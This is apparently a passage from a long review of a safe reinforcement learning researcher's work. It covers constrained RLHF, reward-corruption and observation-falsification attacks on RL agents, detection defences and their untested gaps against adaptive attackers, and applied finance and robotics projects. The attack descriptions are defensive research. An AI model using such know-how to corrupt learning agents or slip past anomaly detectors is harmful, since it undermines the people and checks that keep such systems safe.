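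The 2015 survey is most dated on neural networks. It came out just as deep reinforcement learning, which uses large networks, was taking off, and several of the networks it covers are small ones that evolve. García and Fernández thought it "almost impossible" to build safe exploration into such methods, because it's hard to extract knowledge from a network's weights. Later researchers found ways round this. Kushwaha and colleagues describe a 2018 "safety layer" by Dalal and colleagues, which keeps the agent's actions within set limits by adjusting them, without anyone having to interpret the weights. The survey also calls many constrained problems computationally intractable, whereas many later algorithms satisfy the constraints only approximately.

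The constrained criterion is now used to train language models, which the 2015 survey does not discuss. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes an earlier method, Safe RLHF, in which one model scores a language model's answers for helpfulness and another scores them for harm. Training maximises average helpfulness while keeping average harm below a limit. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues add a guarantee that the result is safe with high probability. They tested their method on three small language models. The guarantee resembles the survey's "chance constraints", which must hold with at least a chosen probability.

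The resemblance isn't evidence of influence. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* cites work by Altman and Chow for the constrained formulation, which García and Fernández also took from Altman's work. Language models also raise a problem that the survey barely touches. A designer can define a helicopter crash or a bankruptcy in advance, but developers have to train a model on human preferences to recognise a harmful answer. The closest thing in the survey is a set of methods in which people reward an agent by pressing a button or saying "good" or "bad".

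### His view of safety

In the survey, safety means preventing damage to the agent, the learning system and anything around them. García and Fernández mention longer-lasting robots as one benefit. They want an agent to detect danger automatically from its first steps and, when it does, to set its goal aside temporarily, for instance by asking a teacher for help. They don't want detection to depend on a person's intuition, because a human teacher may step in once and then ignore a nearly identical situation, or may change their mind about what is risky. Constant supervision also takes time and money.

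Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, by contrast, believe every real-world application must give humans a way to intervene. The positions are compatible, since a system can both detect danger automatically and have an emergency stop. But García and Fernández's definition doesn't require an emergency stop, which matters most when automatic detection fails, for example when the agent mistakes a dangerous state for a familiar one.

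The survey considers dangers that come from chance, ignorance and the agent's own exploration. García's later work on attacks also considers people who want the agent to fail. The survey doesn't deal with agents that pursue the wrong objective, a problem that Kushwaha and colleagues treat as complementary to safe reinforcement learning. It also takes no position on regulation or on the risks of much more capable AI.

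## Later experiments and applied projects

After the 2015 survey, García worked mainly on attacks against learning agents, on finance and on robots. Only the work on attacks is directly about safety. A paper on insurance prices uses a constraint, one of the survey's main tools, for a commercial purpose. His papers on market making, freight, care robots and transfer between tasks address other problems, though some of their results are relevant to risk.

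### Tampering with learning agents

A well-trained agent can still fail if an attacker falsifies its observations. An attacker can also alter the agent's actions or, during training, its rewards. The changes to the observations can be very small, because neural networks sometimes react badly to differences that a person would hardly notice.

In 2020 García, Majadas and Fernández published a paper on learning attack policies with multi-objective reinforcement learning. Their attacker aims to do a lot of harm while intervening rarely, because constant interference is easy to notice. Majadas, García and Fernández (2024) used this attacker to test a defence in *Clustering-based attack detection for adversarial reinforcement learning*. They explain that a weight w sets the balance between the two aims, with priority given to harm at w = 1 and to a low number of interventions at w = 0.

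García had already worked on this kind of problem as first author of the 2017 and 2019 papers with Iglesias on agents with several objectives, one about robotic tasks and the other about exploration. Such agents usually have no single best policy, because doing better on one objective can mean doing worse on another.

In *Disturbing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Corrupted Rewards* (2021), Majadas, García and Fernández studied attacks that falsify an agent's rewards. They generated 50 grids of 20 × 20 squares, with obstacles and with goals 20 to 25 steps from the start. The agent earned 0.25, 0.5 or 1 at a goal and nothing elsewhere. Each time the agent reached a goal, the attacker reversed the sign of the reward with probability p. In the main tests, the attacks began after 1,000 episodes, when the agent already knew a route.

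At p = 0.3, every agent got much worse within a few episodes. Some agents that occasionally chose a random action partly recovered, but one that never explored did not. Above p = 0.4, all the learned policies failed. Agents that started with full exploration and reduced it steadily to zero over 5,000 episodes did better. With p below 0.3, they reached a goal in only a few more steps than they needed without an attack.

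The average reward at a goal under attack is (1 − 2p)r. At p = 0.3 that is still positive, at 0.4r, so going to the goal remains the right policy. The agent fails because its learning rate of 0.125 gives so much weight to recent rewards. Each new reward makes up an eighth of the new estimate, so six reversed rewards in a row are enough to push an estimate from r to below zero. The goal then looks worse than wandering, and an agent that never explores won't return to correct its estimate.

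This also explains why the attacker needed the fewest false rewards in total when it attacked in every episode, a result that Majadas and colleagues call counterintuitive. But it weakens their argument that the results should generalize because they used a standard learning rate. With a lower rate, the attacker would need a longer run of false rewards.

### Defences built on familiarity

In *Instance-based defense against adversarial attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Garcia Polo and Sagredo Olivenza argue that research on defences could borrow much more from safe reinforcement learning, and they take the main idea of their own defence from that field. Its risk function, like PI-SRL's, depends on the distance from known states, but here the agent has finished training, and a large distance suggests that someone has altered its sensor readings. They tested the defence on four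 Atari games and call it effective. García was the first of two authors and wrote the paper without Fernández, so it is the best evidence that García himself was interested in the link between safe reinforcement learning and defence against adversarial attacks.

García was also fourth of five authors on a workshop paper from the same year. Villanueva, Villacañas and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Policies Through Density Estimation*, had automated trading in mind, where false data could cost a company millions. Their defence tries to repair a false observation as well as detect it:

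1. The trained agent runs for 500 episodes without attacks, and the system stores every transition (the state, the action, the next state and the reward).
2. In use, the system estimates how common transitions like the latest one are in the stored data. If the latest is rarer than anything stored, the system treats the next state as false.
3. It then looks up stored transitions with a similar starting state, action and reward, and replaces the false state with a weighted average of the states that followed.

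Villanueva and colleagues tested eight ways of doing the second step on four standard simulated tasks. On the pole-balancing task, the agent scored 200 without attack and between 51 and 117 under three kinds of attack. Several versions of the defence restored the full score against two of the attacks. None recovered much against the third, which is used when the agent expects a high return. Each repair is slightly wrong, and under repeated attack the errors build up until the detector fails too.

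Some versions did worse than no defence when the data was scaled unsuitably, and the best scaling differed from task to task. Villanueva and colleagues also report the best of several settings for each detector. These results are probably optimistic, because someone who doesn't know which attack to expect couldn't choose the settings that way.

The 2024 detector is simpler. Majadas was the first author and García the second. It too starts with transitions from a trained agent that nobody is attacking, about 25,000 for each task. A clustering algorithm sorts them into up to 1,024 groups, each with a centre cᵢ. The radius βᵢ of a group is the average distance of its members from the centre. For each new transition τ, the detector finds the nearest centre cⱼ and raises an alarm if

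d(τ, cⱼ) > βⱼ.

Majadas and colleagues use a small maze to explain why the detector checks whole transitions. In their example, the attacker makes the agent believe it is in a different square from its real one. Both squares are familiar, so a detector that checks only states would miss the attack. A detector that checks transitions can detect it, because the agent could not have moved from its previous square to the false one in a single step. The objection to checking only states also seems to apply to García's 2022 defence, which measures the distance between states.

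The table gives the detector's accuracy with 1,024 groups. The first two rows are the 2020 attacker with different weights.

| Attack | Grid world | Pole balancing | Mountain car | Acrobot (a two-part swinging arm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, harm first | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Learned, few interventions first | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| At every step | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
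| When the agent expects a high return | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| When the choice of action matters most | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 1.00 |

These figures appear to count the attacks the detector caught, not its false alarms. False alarms could be a serious problem because the radius is an average. Unless all members of a group are equally far from the centre, some normal transitions must lie outside the radius, and often about half will. This problem does not arise in the grid world, which has so few distinct transitions that each can have its own group. In the other tasks, the detector would probably raise alarms quite often with no attacker present.

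Majadas and colleagues studied false alarms separately by trying a range of thresholds. They also found that the learned attacks cause extra false alarms, because these attacks push the agent into places it has never been, where its normal behaviour looks suspicious even after the attacker has stopped.

When the alarm goes off, the system stops the agent, which is acceptable in a grid world but not when the agent is flying a helicopter. PI-SRL instead hands control to a baseline behaviour. Repairing the false data would let the agent continue. Majadas and colleagues leave this to future work, although Majadas and García had already tried it in a workshop paper they co-wrote in 2022.

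Neither the 2022 workshop paper nor the 2024 paper tests the defence against an attacker who knows how it works and tries to evade it, which is the biggest gap in both. Villanueva and colleagues avoided neural networks in their defence, citing earlier work in which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke many published detectors by adapting their attack to them.

### Insurance, markets and freight

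In *Reinforcement learning for pricing strategy optimization in the insurance industry* (2019), Elena Krasheninnikova, García, Roberto Maestre and Fernández studied what an insurer should charge customers at renewal. Higher prices bring in more from each customer but drive some away. Suppose 100 customers pay €500 each, or €50,000 in total. A 10% price rise would increase revenue to €52,250 if five of them left, but reduce it to €48,400 if twelve did.

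They tried two versions of the problem. In one the agent simply maximises revenue. In the other it has to

maximise expected revenue subject to retention ≥ a chosen threshold.

The second is the survey's constrained criterion, applied to lost customers instead of crashes. It fits García and Fernández's broad definition of safe reinforcement learning, but it protects the insurer's business. *Reinforcement Learning applied to Insurance Portfolio Pursuit* (2024), a paper by other researchers, notes that the 2019 method considers the whole set of customers, which makes pricing a sequence of connected decisions. Some other work on insurance prices treats each quote separately.

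The data came from the insurance division of BBVA, a large Spanish bank. This is the most realistic of García's finance papers because the customers were real, not invented for a simulator. But the company's records cover only customers' reactions to the prices they were offered. A learning agent is useful when it proposes different prices, and the reactions to those must be estimated. García also co-wrote a 2023 paper on measuring uncertainty in offline reinforcement learning, which has the same difficulty because the agent learns only from recorded data.

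His market-making research began in a simulator. A market maker offers to buy and sell the same share at slightly different prices. It earns the difference (the spread) but risks a loss on the shares it holds if the price moves. In *Deep Q-Learning Market Makers in a Multi-Agent Simulated Stock Market*, Fernández Vicente, Fernández Rebollo and García Polo (2021) trained agents to do this in ABIDES, a stock exchange simulator.

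The agent's state has ten numbers. They cover its recent trades, the shares it holds now and held before, the latest price change, the current and previous market spread, and the volume traded. At each step it makes three choices:

- its spread for buying, from zero to twice the market's, in 11 steps;
- its spread for selling, on the same scale;
- how much of its holding to sell off to reduce risk: 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%.

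That gives 11 × 11 × 5 = 605 possible actions. A neural network estimates the return from each. The reward is

r = income from spreads + change in the value of the shares held − cost of selling off shares.

Suppose the market spread is 2 cents and the agent quotes a spread of 1.6 cents. It trades 100 shares and earns $1.60. It also holds 500 shares, so it gains $5 when the price rises by a cent. Selling off 100 shares at the market spread costs $2, which leaves a reward of $4.60. If the price fell by a cent instead, the reward would be −$5.40. In this example, the price movement affects the reward more than the trading does, and the formula includes no penalty for taking that risk.

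Each simulation covered two hours of trading. A single learning agent made $159,000 on average over 250 simulations, while two simple competitors, which set their prices at random, lost money. With three learning agents in the same market, only one made a profit on average. In the last experiment, two trained agents with fixed policies competed with one that was still learning:

| Market maker | Mean profit (thousand dollars) | Standard deviation | Worst result |
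|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without learning rivals, then fixed | 780 | 1,442 | −8,187 |
| Trained against learning rivals, then fixed | 165 | 742 | −3,622 |
| Still learning | 121 | 138 | −76 |

The first agent has by far the highest expected return but ranks last by the worst-case criterion, with a loss of more than $8 million. Although the paper isn't about safety, this result illustrates the choice between criteria that the survey describes. Fernández Vicente and colleagues conclude that agents that keep adapting are a better choice than fixed ones, however good the fixed policy was at first.

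These results came from a simulated market with no transaction fees, where 50 investors always traded with whichever market maker had the narrowest spread. Real investors don't all behave like that, so the dollar amounts mean little outside the simulator. The finding that a fixed policy can become risky when its competitors change is more likely to hold in real markets.

The same three authors have continued to work on the subject. The Planning and Learning Group lists a 2023 article on managing a market maker's holdings and a 2025 article on weighting several policies as the market changes, giving recent results more weight. The 2026 article returns to García's interest in problems with several objectives and uses Pareto fronts, which are sets of strategies where no objective can improve without another getting worse. Óscar Fernández Vicente is first author of all of these articles, so García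 was probably more of a senior collaborator.

García was first author of two works on freight, the TIMIPLAN chapter and the 2013 article, which combined automated planning with linear programming, a standard method for finding the best way to use limited resources. Neither is about safe learning.

### Robots for people, and learning across tasks

CLARC is a robot that helps doctors carry out comprehensive geriatric assessments, which are broad checks of an older patient's health and abilities. García is listed as an author on several of the project's papers from 2017 to 2021. He is eleventh of 20 authors on the 2017 paper that presents the robot, and third of five on two papers about automated planning for it, from 2018 and 2020. The planning papers are a better guide to what he did than those with long author lists, because they have fewer authors and are close to his group's expertise.

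The team involved users early in designing the robot for care centres, which is the subject of a 2017 paper with García as fifth of nine authors. He was second of 12 authors on a 2021 framework for evaluating robots of this kind. The framework added measures of accessibility, meaning how well people with different abilities can use the robots. A 2022 publication assesses a pilot with patients in a hospital. García is not among its seven authors, though Fernández is.

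A trial like this can show things a simulator can't, such as whether an 85-year-old understands the robot's instructions or wants to talk to it. It provides much weaker evidence about rare accidents. If 30 patients used a robot without harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 10%, at the 95% confidence level. A simulator can run thousands of episodes and let the agent fail in many of them, as in García's helicopter experiments, but it produces only the failures its designers thought of. García's safety methods and the CLARC robot would have complemented each other, but the CLARC papers he co-wrote are about planning, design and evaluation, not safe learning.

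His most recent robotics-related article, from February 2025, is about transferring what an agent has learned in one control task to another. García is first author, with Iñaki Rañó, J. Miguel Burés, Xosé R. Fernández-Vidal and Roberto Iglesias. For this transfer, the agent first has to know which states and actions in the two tasks correspond. The method in the 2010 article on policy reuse relied on a mapping between the tasks, while the 2025 method learns the correspondence from recorded runs of both tasks, only some of which are matched with each other.

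This isn't safety research in itself, but a wrong correspondence could lead an agent to treat a dangerous action as a familiar one.
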